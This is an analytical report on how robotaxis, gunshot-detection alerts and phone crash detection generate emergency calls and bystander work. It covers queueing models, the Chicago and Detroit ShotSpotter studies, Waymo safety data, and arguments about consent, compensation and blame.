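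People also get better at being interrupted. In the laboratory, those who get no warning before an interruption learn to resume faster with practice. *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks* found that nurses corrected 68% of their own errors, although errors and near misses still rose with the amount of interruption. Firefighters, police officers and dispatchers are used to switching between tasks, so results from students probably exaggerate how badly they would cope. But the Sydney doctors were used to interruptions too, and they still seem to have made more errors.

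### What carries over to the street

When the police officer moved the Waymo during the Austin shooting, the interruption had several features that made resuming a task harder in experiments. It lasted minutes instead of seconds, required thought, and gave him little chance to prepare. The scene around him also kept changing. Students who returned to their emails found them unchanged, but an officer returning to an emergency may need to find out what has happened in the meantime, even if he remembers his goal perfectly.

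Teamwork and visible cues also make it easier for an emergency worker to return to an interrupted task. A colleague can take over or tell him what to do next, and much of the work leaves cues such as an open ambulance door or a patient on a stretcher. Laboratory participants usually had to recover their place alone.

For most passers-by, the resumption lag is probably close to zero. Someone walking home in Tallinn who pushes a robot out of the snow can then just keep walking. Interruption was riskier for the restaurant worker in England who stopped placing cones around an open basement, because a forgotten cone could lead to a fall, but the worker could see which cones were missing. The volunteer who leaves a difficult piece of code to check a fabricated bug report is much more like the people in the office studies, and may have the most to reconstruct afterwards.

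None of these experiments or field studies measured an interruption by a robotaxi, a delivery robot or an AI agent acting on its own. They support the general claim that recovering from an interruption can take time and effort and lead to mistakes, but they don't provide a standard number of minutes to add to each incident. They also don't show whether a machine that can't explain its problem is more tiring to deal with than a person who can. Mark's participants agreed to take part and were paid 12 euros, so their stress ratings don't show how it feels to do the same work unpaid for a company one never chose to deal with.

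Public accounts of the Austin shooting do not report how long the responders who dealt with the Waymos took to resume their other work, or whether any of them missed a step when they resumed it.

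## What happens to other callers when machines generate emergency calls?

A crew waking a robotaxi passenger can't respond to another call. If someone else needs help in that half hour, they wait longer or get a crew from farther away. How often this happens depends mostly on how busy the crews already are. The best evidence comes from Chicago, where automatic gunshot alerts seem to have made people with unrelated emergencies wait longer for the police.

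### Why a few more calls can mean much longer waits

The simplest model has one crew and a queue. Calls arrive at random, the crew takes them in order, and the time each call needs varies randomly (strictly, exponentially) around an average of S minutes. Let u be the share of time the crew is busy. The average wait W then follows in three steps:

1. A new caller waits for every call already in the system, including the one in progress. If there are L of these on average and each needs S more minutes, W = L × S.
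2. If λ calls arrive per minute and each stays in the system for W + S minutes, then L = λ(W + S).
3. The crew is busy for a share u = λS of the time. Combining the first two steps gives W = u(W + S), so W = S × u/(1−u).

Suppose, for illustration, that each call takes a crew 30 minutes and the crew is busy 70% of the time. The average wait is then 30 × 0.70/0.30 = 70 minutes. With 10% more calls, the crew is busy 77% of the time and the average wait rises by 43%, to about 100 minutes (30 × 0.77/0.23).

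The same 10% does much less harm to a crew with time to spare, and much more to one that is already stretched:

| Share of time busy | After 10% more calls | Average wait before | Average wait after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 7.5 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 13% |
| 50% | 55% | 30 minutes | 37 minutes | 22% |
| 70% | 77% | 70 minutes | 100 minutes | 43% |
| 85% | 93.5% | 170 minutes | 432 minutes | 154% |

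In the model, a single extra call also adds a total of S × u/(1−u)² minutes to other callers' waits. For the crew that is busy 70% of the time, a false alarm that takes half an hour adds about 233 minutes, or nearly four hours.

Real emergency dispatch differs from this example, most importantly because a city has many crews, and a caller waits only if all the suitable ones are busy. With ten crews sharing the same queue, each busy 70% of the time, the average wait in this example is about 2.2 minutes instead of 70. If calls increase by 10%, the wait roughly doubles to about 4.5 minutes, but the extra delay is still far smaller than with one crew.

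Dispatchers also rank calls by urgency. An extra low-priority call mostly delays other low-priority callers, while one near the front of the queue can delay almost anyone. Sleeper calls tend to go near the front because dispatchers often have to assume the worst. When the nearest crew is busy, the dispatcher may send one from farther away, so part of the delay is longer travel time.

Dispatchers can reduce the effect by pulling a crew off a minor job or borrowing one from the next district, but real emergencies often come in clusters, which makes waits longer than the model predicts. The formula explains well why a few extra calls can matter, but the size of the effect in a real city has to be measured.

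### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones on buildings and streetlights. Software detects sounds that could be gunfire and locates their source, and a reviewer at the company, SoundThinking, filters out false alarms. The police then send officers to search the spot for victims, witnesses and evidence.

*The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, Journal of Human Resources, July 2026) examines how this work affected other 911 callers in Chicago. For calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%.

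The averages in Topper and Ferrazares' 2024 draft of *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* help put these percentages in context. The draft focuses on Priority 1 calls, which may involve an imminent threat to life, an injury or major damage to property. On average, dispatchers took about five minutes to find an officer to send, and the officer arrived about 13 minutes after the call. The delays therefore amount to roughly one minute before dispatch and a little under two minutes by arrival. Only about 3% of these calls led to an arrest, so a 9% fall in arrests means roughly one fewer arrest for every 370 calls.

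Chicago introduced the sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts, a few at a time, between early 2017 and May 2018. The other ten never got them. Topper and Ferrazares compared the change in response times in districts that got sensors with the change over the same period in districts that did not have them, or did not have them yet. They did this to separate the effect of the alerts from everything else that changed in the city. They also allowed for the type of call, the date and the hour of the day.

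This method works if response times in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the sensors. Nobody can check that directly, but the two groups' times did not visibly diverge in the year before the sensors arrived.

The draft also tests whether the delays came from officers being busy, as the queue model would predict. The city averaged about 70 alerts a day once all 12 districts had sensors. Officers spent about 20 minutes at each scene, and three or four of them usually went, so the alerts used about 75 officer-hours a day. The delays were largest when officers were scarce:

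- On days when a district had fewer officers on duty than usual, dispatch slowed by 27%. On better-staffed days it slowed by 14%.
- Between 7 am and 3 pm, when there were few alerts, officers arrived at other calls about as fast as before. Between 3 pm and 11 pm, they arrived nearly three minutes later.
- Each additional alert in a district went with an average delay of six seconds in dispatching that day's other Priority 1 calls.

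A district handled about 73 of those calls a day, so an average delay of six seconds per call meant that one alert added about seven minutes of waiting in total. Probably most callers waited no longer than usual and a few waited much longer.

### How far to trust the Chicago result

One objection is that there were too few alerts to cause such delays. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) points out that Chicago gets 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls a month and 2,000 to 3,000 alerts without a matching 911 call. Those alerts add about 6% more work, or less if they take less time than other calls.

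The draft's staffing figures strengthen the objection. Seventy-five officer-hours a day across 12 districts is about six hours per district. Even the most thinly staffed district had 231 officer-hours on its worst day, so the alerts used less than 3% of officers' time on average.

In the one-crew model, raising the share of time the crew is busy from 70% to 73% lengthens the wait by about 16%, and the proportional effect is larger with several crews. So a 22% delay is possible, but only if the officers who answer calls were already fairly busy. They were probably busier than the total hours suggest, because many officers on duty do other work and most alerts came in the evening and at night. The small number of alerts is a reason to check the result carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

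Another weakness is that about 45% of the arrival times in the draft are missing, probably because officers did not report them. The dispatch times are complete, so the 22% figure for dispatch is more reliable than the 13% figure for arrival. When Topper and Ferrazares left out the ten districts that never got sensors, the estimated delays were still positive but too imprecise to be convincing. They attribute the imprecision to losing about half the data, which is reasonable, but it means the result relies on comparisons with districts that had less gun crime.

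Gun violence in Chicago rose in 2020, which could have kept officers in the ShotSpotter districts busier regardless of the alerts. The result holds without 2020, but the same problem could affect 2021 and 2022. The estimate of six seconds per alert has a similar problem, because a violent night produces both more alerts and more other work.

The city introduced support centres with new policing software at about the same time as the sensors, but accounting for these centres made little difference to the results.

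The delays probably did some harm, though it is hard to say how much. The draft reports that police arrived 69 seconds later at calls for emergency medical services. Ambulance crews in Chicago have to wait for the police when a scene might be dangerous, so some patients may have waited longer for treatment. Topper and Ferrazares cite a study in which each extra minute of response time raised mortality by 8% to 17%. But that study measured response times for emergency medical services. Paramedics in many of the Chicago cases presumably didn't need to wait for the police, so multiplying the two figures would exaggerate the number of deaths.

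Chicago's experience is fairly good evidence that automated calls can delay police responses to other callers when a force is busy. It is weaker evidence of the exact delay, which should be shorter in departments with more spare officers.

### Detroit found no slower travel

Detroit has spent $7 million on ShotSpotter, according to Michigan Advance's *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (2026). In *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, Davis et al. compared areas that got sensors in March 2021 with areas that did not get them until October 2022. Gunshot-related calls rose 322% in the areas with sensors, but officers' travel times did not change significantly.

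The Detroit result is mostly compatible with the Chicago one. Travel time starts when an officer sets off, so it leaves out the wait for an officer to become free. In the Chicago draft, more than half of the total delay came before dispatch. Detroit could have had the same problem without any change in travel times.

Calls about other Priority 1 emergencies also fell by 10.4% in the areas with sensors. If fewer emergencies occurred, the time officers saved could have offset part of the additional work. They would have saved less time if the fall came from changes in how people report incidents or how the police record them.

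A separate study of Detroit also found no difference in officers' response times. It was still under peer review when two of its researchers discussed it in The Conversation (2026). One of them, Tian An Wong, did not specify whether the response times included the time before dispatch or covered calls unrelated to gunfire. The team also found that, of 5,853 alerts, only 798 led to the recovery of a gun and only two to an arrest.

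The same study provides some evidence that machine calls replace human ones only temporarily. In the areas with sensors, 911 calls about gunshots fell by 47% at first but returned to their earlier level after about a year. From then on, the alerts came on top of the calls and so added work.

### What happened when Chicago switched the sensors off

Chicago ended its contract in September 2024. If alerts had been delaying other callers, response times should have improved most in the places that used to have sensors. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compares police beats, the small areas that make up a district, on the basis of Priority 1 calls that were not about gunshots:

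| Comparison | Improvement in beats that had sensors | Improvement in other beats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.2 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| First nine months of 2024 and of 2025 | 2.36 minutes | 1.10 minutes | 1.26 minutes |

The project's headline figure of 4.2 minutes is much too high as an estimate of the shutdown's effect. SoundThinking, which has a stake in the answer, objected to the figure in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, and several of its criticisms are right. Response times improved almost everywhere, so only the difference between the two groups of beats could be due to the sensors. Also, the six months before the shutdown were mostly summer and the six after were mostly winter, when Chicago's police get fewer calls.

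SoundThinking also found that, in the project's monthly data, the beats that had lost their sensors did not clearly outperform the others until December. Switching off the alerts should have freed officers immediately, so a gap that opened three months later seems more likely to be due to winter than to the end of ShotSpotter.

The company's complaint that the project left out gunshot calls is weaker. Leaving them out would be a mistake in a study of whether ShotSpotter helps gunshot victims, but it is right for a study of what happened to everyone else. City Journal, which is otherwise scathing about the analysis, also sees nothing inherently wrong with studying those calls separately, though it thinks the project should have been more open about it.

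SoundThinking predicted that a proper year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect. The second row of the table is such a comparison, and the beats that had sensors still improved by 1.26 minutes more than the others. That is close to the delay of just under two minutes that Topper and Ferrazares estimated when the sensors arrived.

The match between the two results may be partly coincidence. Violent crime fell by 11% in the beats that had sensors, and less crime also frees officers. The project gives no margin of error, and City Journal notes that the city records response times unreliably. The results from the removal therefore add a little support to the earlier study. They would add more if someone repeated the analysis as carefully as Topper and Ferrazares studied the rollout.

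### Faster help for people near gunfire

A delay for other callers might be worth it if the alerts got help to shooting victims sooner. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, funded a large study of ShotSpotter in Kansas City and Chicago, and its summary lists faster police responses to gunfire as a main finding.

Eric Piza, who led the research, reports in *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* (2024) that alerts in Kansas City came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident. This cut nearly 12% from the total time needed for police and an ambulance to respond and get a victim to hospital.

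The full report, *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024), used location data from patrol cars to measure how long officers took to reach the scene of gunfire once their car was within 500 metres of the reported location. In Kansas City, they took 267 seconds after an alert and 391 seconds after a 911 call, probably because the alert gave a more precise location. In Chicago, they took 139 seconds after an alert and 149 seconds after a 911 call.

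South Side Weekly contrasts Chicago's ten-second advantage with the police department's own figures, which showed a gap of 70 seconds in early 2024. The two are compatible because the ten seconds covers only the last 500 metres and so excludes any time gained from an earlier alert. The police figures include more of the response, but they depend on officers reporting their own arrival.

It is less clear whether the faster response saves many lives. SoundThinking cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate that the system may have saved about 85 gunshot victims a year in Chicago, with roughly a three-in-four chance that it saved any lives. Piza found no reduction in fatal shootings in either city and no increase in the share of shootings that police solved.

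Many of the alerts also sent officers to places where they found nothing. Police in Durham, North Carolina, received 1,447 reports of gunshots during a pilot, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation*. About 825 of these (57%) came only from the sensors. Police could confirm 282 of all the reports, of which about 73 (26%) came only from the sensors. So officers responded to about 11 sensor-only reports for each one they confirmed, compared with between three and four for reports that came only from a 911 call.

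An unconfirmed report may still be of real gunfire, because some guns leave no shell casings and some people who were shot at don't want to talk to the police. But people called 911 about 50 of the 52 incidents in which someone was wounded or killed, so at most two of those depended on the sensors alone. In the other 50, any benefit from the sensors came from speed or a better location.

A city could reasonably decide for or against responding to machine-generated calls. Responding would bring quicker help to some gunshot victims but slower help to a larger number of other callers, and the right choice depends a lot on how many officers the city has to spare.

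### Skiers, phones and 911

With Apple's crash detection, a city or county never gets to make that decision. Apple introduced the feature in September 2022 on the iPhone 14 and that year's new watches. When the sensors detect what looks like a severe car crash, the device sounds an alarm and starts a countdown. If the owner doesn't respond, it calls emergency services and plays a recorded message with the location.

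Skiing involves sudden stops and falls, and a skier may not notice an alarm under a thick jacket. Dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, which has several large ski resorts, received 71 automated calls in one weekend the following winter, none of them for a real emergency.

Dispatchers can't hang up on these calls, because the line would probably be silent after a bad crash too. They have to listen, try to call the owner back and perhaps ask the ski patrol to look. If each call took three minutes, an invented figure, the 71 calls would have taken more than three and a half hours of dispatchers' time that weekend.

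The crash calls took up the dispatchers who answer the phone, whereas Chicago's gunshot alerts mostly delayed callers who had already spoken to someone and were waiting for an officer. Dispatchers can't rank calls by urgency until they answer them, so a person reporting a heart attack can end up waiting behind an automatic call from a skier's phone. A small rural dispatch centre is also closer to the one-crew model than Chicago is, because it may have only a few people on duty.

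Apple adjusted the feature in several software updates that winter and spring. Its release notes called the changes "optimizations" and did not explain them. Even if calls in Summit County fell that spring, that would be weak evidence that the changes worked, because the ski season was ending. False calls were still occurring in June 2023, when dispatchers in Coffee County, Tennessee, complained about a wave of them from the Bonnaroo music festival, where phones apparently mistook dancing for car crashes.

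The feature has also called for help after real crashes in which the driver could not. But Apple set the balance between missed crashes and false calls, while the counties bore most of the burden of the false calls. Apple had some reason to reduce them, because skiers disliked having to explain them to dispatchers and the news coverage was embarrassing. It could also do so most easily, since one update reaches millions of phones. Summit County could only hire more dispatchers or ask skiers to update their phones.

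### How much of this applies to robotaxis

Detroit and Chicago bought their gunshot alerts. They chose which neighbourhoods to cover, decided how urgently officers should respond, and could have hired more officers to handle the extra work. Chicago ended its contract when it no longer wanted the alerts. Sleeper calls are much more like Apple's crash calls. A private product generates them, its users and maker get the main benefit, and the city has no contract to cancel.

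Robotaxi companies have an advantage over Apple, however, because a remote assistant listens and looks into the car before anyone calls 911 and filters out many of the harmless cases. Apple's phones had only a countdown. Remote review helps but doesn't solve the problem, since ShotSpotter also has human reviewers and officers still went to many scenes where they found nothing. Unlike SoundThinking, ShotSpotter's maker, a robotaxi company can also reduce its calls by sending its own worker to a passenger who is clearly breathing.

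The biggest difference is the number of calls. Austin's sleeper calls came about once every three days in Waymo's first nine months there, while Chicago had about 70 gunshot alerts a day, roughly 200 times as many. If each of the 99 sleeper calls kept a crew busy for half an hour (an invented figure), they would have taken about 50 crew-hours in total. The average delay to other callers in Austin was almost certainly too small for a study like Topper and Ferrazares' to detect, and it would probably remain small even with ten times as many calls.

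The ShotSpotter studies are about police officers, whereas sleeper calls usually go to firefighters and paramedics. Cities space out fire stations so that a crew can arrive quickly, which often leaves crews with a good deal of free time between calls. In the one-crew example, a crew that is busy 20% of the time is little affected by 10% more work. Ambulances tend to be busier, so a call that ties up an ambulance as well as a fire engine does more harm than one that needs only the engine.

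Surges in robotaxi problems probably matter more than the average, though, because some of the events that stop the cars also keep emergency services busy. San Francisco's blackout in December 2025 is the clearest example. A power cut can bring fires, people stuck in lifts and collisions at dark junctions, just as the cars begin to block roads and occupy the city's emergency staff. In the illustrative table, ten per cent more work adds a minute to the average wait when the crew is mostly free (top row) and more than four hours when it is busy 85% of the time (bottom row). The bottom row is closer to what happens in a blackout. A yearly total of robotaxi calls would not show how many came when the crew was already busy.

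The best data for checking this would be when each robotaxi call came in, when the crew became free again, and how many other crews were available. Dispatch centres normally record most of this. A city could use those records to look for callers who waited while the nearest crew was dealing with a robotaxi, rather than infer the delay from averages.

A department can also protect other callers by responding less urgently to machine-generated calls, much as nurses learn to walk to alarms that are nearly always false. For calls about passengers who appear to be asleep, that would put anyone who has actually collapsed at risk. Reducing the number of harmless calls is safer, but only the operator can do that. Fines like those many cities already charge for false burglar alarms would be a crude way to encourage it.

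## Is it wrong to use people's attention without their agreement?

A robotaxi company can often prevent a harmless emergency call more easily than a city can answer it. That alone doesn't make it wrong to leave the call to the city, because people take up each other's time without asking all day long. The complaint against operators needs an argument, roughly this one:

1. Noticing, judging and fixing an AI agent's problem is work.
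2. Bystanders did not agree to do it.
3. They cannot easily refuse.
4. The operator gains from the work and could do it itself.
5. Anyone who gains from such work, and could do it, should either do it or pay for it.
6. So the operator should do the work or pay for it.

It is fair to call it work when a fire crew answers a sleeper call or a volunteer deals with a fabricated bug report. Waymo pays gig workers to shut car doors, which is a smaller job than either. Stepping around a delivery robot is different, because people owe each other some patience on a pavement and nobody would expect to be paid for it. So the argument applies much better to the larger tasks than to those that take two seconds.

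It is less obvious who did not agree, because firefighters signed up to answer whatever calls come in. The main party that did not agree is the city that pays them, along with passers-by and volunteers.

How easily people can refuse varies a lot. A pedestrian can walk past a robot stuck in the snow. A dispatcher who hears that a passenger may not be breathing has no real choice, and neither does a driver blocked by a motionless car.

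Operators gain from the help. Ditto Kasendar, whom firefighters woke in a Waymo in Los Angeles, said the response made him even more likely to use the service, according to TTNews. The city's fire crew had in effect improved Waymo's customer service. But operators can't always do this work themselves. A roadside worker can wake someone who is clearly breathing but can't replace a paramedic, and no company can keep a worker within a minute of every car. In those cases, the argument supports only making the operator pay for the help.

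The general principle in step 5 is the most debatable part. Someone who faints in the street gains from help that strangers can't decently refuse, and nobody thinks they should pay for it, because they had no way to help themselves. A driver whose car breaks down could have paid for a tow truck, yet most people would give the car a push and expect nothing in return, since they might need a push themselves one day. A robotaxi company has thousands of cars that may need a push but will probably never give one, so it can't appeal to this reciprocity.

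### Three complaints that need different answers

People who object to robotaxis, delivery robots or AI-written emails often conflate three complaints, but a remedy for one may not resolve the others.

| Complaint | Who has a good case | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consent | Cities that had no say, people who get an agent's emails | A vote, or a way to refuse | Payment afterwards |
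| No compensation | Fire departments, volunteer maintainers | Payment, or the operator's own staff | A vote in favour of the agents |
| Unfair distribution | Wheelchair users, callers who wait longer for a crew | Protection for the people who lose most | A payment into the city's general budget |

Simon Willison objected to the AI-run café in Stockholm because it took up people's time without their consent, so paying the suppliers would not have fully answered his objection. Pittsburgh's task force on disabilities objected to scooters blocking the pavement because it was worried about who would bear the burden.

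For emergency services, the strongest complaint is probably the lack of compensation. Cities already accept plenty of work they didn't individually approve, but when one business causes a lot of that work, they usually have some way to recover the cost.

### Human drivers cause emergencies too

People already put up with impositions they never agreed to, such as broken-down taxis, bar fights and new football stadiums nearby. Ordinary driving imposes far more on the public than robotaxis have. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, a letter to three US senators, Smith (2026) calls the age of the automobile an "enormous social experiment" and notes that about a hundred people die on American roads every day.

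This is a good reason to count only the extra attention that robotaxis need. Taxi drivers also get stuck sometimes, but they can usually wake a passenger, follow an officer's hand signals and explain what is wrong. San Francisco's experience suggests that robotaxis do need some extra attention. After Waymo removed the safety staff from its cars there in June 2024, complaints about unplanned stops led the city's transport agency to create a category for dispatchers called "Driverless Car Incidents". Futurism reported that the agency's calls to Waymo about these incidents have since averaged about 20 minutes. Dispatchers don't have to make such a call about a stalled private car, though someone may still have to send a tow truck.

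Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert, made the same point in that report. He said robotaxis impose burdens that human drivers don't, that the benefits may outweigh them, and that "you have to recognize the burdens are being posed".

If human drivers also impose costs without paying for them, consistency suggests charging them too. *Regulating Robotaxis*, which Smith wrote with the law professor Matthew Wansley, explains that this rarely happens because 92% of American households have a motor vehicle and would resist. A few fleet owners are much easier to regulate. But Smith and Wansley warn against rules that distort people's choice between ways of travelling. If a charge on robotaxis alone pushed riders back into private cars that crash more often, first responders could end up with more work.

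### Taxes already pay for emergency services

A family whose kitchen catches fire doesn't expect a bill from the fire department. Cities spread this cost across taxpayers because fires are mostly bad luck and because they want people to call quickly. Robotaxi companies pay taxes too, and a city shouldn't want a remote assistant to hesitate over the cost of a call when a passenger may be dying.

The case for sharing costs is weaker when one company can predict the calls and reduce them. Waymo knows that some passengers will fall asleep tonight, even if it doesn't know which ones. Its tax bill also doesn't rise with each call, so the city covers the extra cost.

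Law professor Bryant Walker Smith wrote in a December 2025 post about the San Francisco blackout that first responders there and in Austin were "effectively subsidizing" both the development and the operation of automated vehicles. He asked for more recognition of this contribution, not payment. By July 2026 he was telling Bloomberg that local governments were "massively subsidizing" the industry, which he thinks weakens the industry's incentive to act.

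The effect on incentives is plausible but hard to test, because companies have other reasons to fix these problems. Waymo changed its software after the blackout even though no city charged it for responders' time. Bad publicity, attention from regulators and lost fares probably prompted the change. Smith's argument applies best to small, repeated calls that never make the news.

"Massively" is harder to defend on the published numbers. If each of Austin's 99 sleeper calls took one crew half an hour, and a crew-hour cost $400 (both invented figures), the calls would have cost the city about $20,000 over nine months. Training could easily cost more. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders by December 2025, and if each spent one hour at $50 an hour (also invented figures), their time would have cost about $1.25 million, spread over many agencies and several years.

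Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, wrote that there is no easy way to capture the cost of responders' roadside assistance. A city could still get fairly close by calculating:

**Subsidy = (staff hours spent on robotaxis − staff hours the same trips would have needed with human drivers) × cost per hour − payments from the company**

The hours should include training, phone calls and meetings as well as time at the scene. Dispatch records can supply much of this if someone marks which calls involved a robotaxi. Both sides of the subtraction should include crashes, so the result could be negative. The formula would still leave out the delay to other callers, which matters more than a crew's wages when the crew would have been on duty anyway.

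It also leaves out what the company learns. When a Waymo gets stuck on a fire hose, its engineers get a rare example they can use to improve every car. That example may be worth far more to Waymo than the firefighters' time cost the city. The best available estimate of its value is probably the cost of a comparable staged test.

### Robotaxis may prevent more emergencies than they cause

The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less is strong. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

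Waymo has since extended the comparison on its safety website to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 841 fewer.

A company's figures about its own product deserve some suspicion, but independent researchers reached a similar conclusion. Robotaxi companies report tiny scrapes that human drivers don't, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports one by one and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also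 cites a study of insurance claims that found substantial reductions.

The results have limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study and often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people can get hurt. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers. But the data ended in 2024, when Waymo had barely started there, so this result is weak evidence about its cars today.

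Nobody seems to have published a calculation that sets the responders' time these cars save against the time they use. A rough attempt for Austin shows what it would involve:

1. Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles there, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. Over its 21.1 million miles in the city, that makes about 58 fewer crashes.
2. The human figure includes an estimate of crashes that nobody reported to the police, which presumably took up little of responders' time. Without them, the difference is about 36.
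3. To make up for the 99 sleeper calls of Waymo's first nine months there, each of the 36 avoided crashes would need to save 2.75 times as much responder time as a sleeper call uses.

The mileage runs to June 2026, well beyond those nine months, so there must have been more sleeper calls by then. If the number of calls had doubled, the ratio would be 5.5.

An injury crash can occupy a fire engine, an ambulance and several police officers, so the savings could be larger even at that ratio. Avoided crashes without injuries would add to the savings, while stuck cars, training and blackouts would count against them. The calculation also assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile with a human driver, which overstates the savings if some riders would otherwise have walked or taken the bus. Robotaxis may well have saved Austin's responders time overall, but these numbers aren't enough to establish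 that.

A net saving would weaken the complaint about compensation, since a city that gains overall has less of a claim for its losses. It would also be a good reason not to set charges so high that they drive robotaxis away. But it would do less to answer the complaint of someone who waits longer for an ambulance because the crew is waking a passenger, and it would not excuse the operator for a call it could have cheaply avoided.

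### Elected governments allowed it

In California, state agencies decide whether robotaxis may operate. The California Public Utilities Commission, which questioned Waymo about the blackout, oversees their deployment, as Axios noted. Texas also regulates driverless cars at state level and bars its cities from making their own rules. San Francisco and Austin still supply the police officers, firefighters and dispatchers. Smith says local officials are often among the best informed and least empowered people in the field.

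So residents of these cities gave real but indirect consent, through the state governments they help elect. Requiring a separate agreement from every fire department would be unworkable, and state rules spare companies from having to follow different rules in each city. But people elsewhere in Texas get a say in the rules without paying for Austin's fire crews, so the state has less reason than the city to worry about the cost.

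The democratic case is weaker elsewhere. About half the country permits self-driving cars, and some other states have no law on them, according to Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026). A company that starts operating in a state without a law can't claim that voters' representatives approved it. City leaders in Boston and Seattle have proposed banning the cars. *Regulating Robotaxis* points out that Uber established itself before governments could enforce their rules or write new ones, and that new requirements get harder to impose as a service becomes popular.

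Smith told the senators that letting communities set their own rules works like a "steam release valve", because people who feel they have some control are less likely to turn against the technology altogether. He supports automated driving, so this is partly advice to the industry. It is also a reason to give cities a say over emergency scenes, even if the state decides everything else.

Permission to operate doesn't include permission to use free labour. A city that issues a building permit isn't agreeing to have its street cleaners clear the rubble. A legislature's approval addresses only the complaint about consent, unless the legislature also considered responders' time and decided that the public should pay for it.

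### When a public trial is acceptable

Medical researchers need the informed consent of everyone they experiment on. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) argues that new technologies are also experiments on society, because some of their effects show up only in use. But he argues that individual consent can't work for them. Nobody can identify everyone a robotaxi will affect. Even if that were possible, each person would have a veto, however much everyone else stood to gain. The information people would need to decide may also not exist yet.

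In its place, van de Poel proposes 16 conditions based on principles from medical ethics. They are obligations that a strong enough reason can override, and he warns against using them as a checklist. Several bear directly on bystanders' attention:

- **Consent.** A democratically legitimate body approves the experiment, and the people in it are informed, can influence it and can withdraw.
- **Compensation.** Harm is reversible or, where that is impossible, compensated.
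- **Distribution.** Hazards and benefits are fairly shared, and vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or benefit particularly from it.
- **Learning.** Developers first use other reasonable ways to find out about the risks, then expand gradually and monitor what happens.

California and Texas have approved robotaxis, but cities there have limited influence over them. Jeffrey Tumlin, former head of San Francisco's transport agency, said Waymo shares no data with the city and rarely works with it on the most important problems, according to BikePortland's *City Council cold on robotaxi bill as lawmakers set vote* (2026). Waymo did answer questions at the city's hearing on the blackout and later changed its procedures, so the city has had some influence, mostly after something went wrong.

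People cannot avoid the streets of their own city. Austin's request that companies keep their cars 1,000 feet away from a major emergency is perhaps the closest thing to an opt-out. It lets responders opt out when their attention is most valuable, provided the company complies quickly.

Lost time can't be given back, so van de Poel's approach suggests compensating people for it. As for who benefits, robotaxis could particularly help people who can't drive because of a disability. That doesn't help a wheelchair user whose way is blocked by a delivery robot, unless that person also benefits from the deliveries.

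Waymo looks weakest on the condition about other ways of learning. As of April 2026, it had not taken up the Austin fire department's offer to rehearse with hose lines and hand signals. According to Smith's letter, a federal advisory committee had warned about robotaxis failing at dark traffic signals a year before the San Francisco blackout. The harm that evening could therefore have been foreseen without a public trial.

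Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have little experience of using it. Waymo's ordinary driving hardly counts as experimental after 271 million miles, although its behaviour in an earthquake still does. As an operator gains experience, it can no longer justify a burden by saying that it is still learning. Sleeper calls have been a known problem since 2023 and are now an ordinary burden of running the service.

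By these standards, a robotaxi trial can be acceptable without every bystander's consent. Leaving cities without data, influence or payment is much harder to defend, because the operator could provide all three without giving anyone a veto. Software agents that write to strangers usually meet the standards less well, because no public body approves them and recipients learn about them only when a message arrives.

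### Who gets the blame when a bystander gets it wrong

People who step in to help can end up with the blame as well as the work. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happens to people who operate automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

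Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention also turned to the safety driver, although investigators found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking.

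Bystanders have even less control than these operators did. One of the men watching the stuck Waymo in Austin said somebody would have to get into it. If he had done so and hit a paramedic, the video would have shown an untrained man driving someone else's car into a shooting scene, and few viewers would have asked first why the car had stopped. An officer might face similar criticism for taking too long. Yet Smith points out that firefighters' gloves can be too bulky for using a phone and that the noise of an emergency can drown out a robotaxi's speakers.

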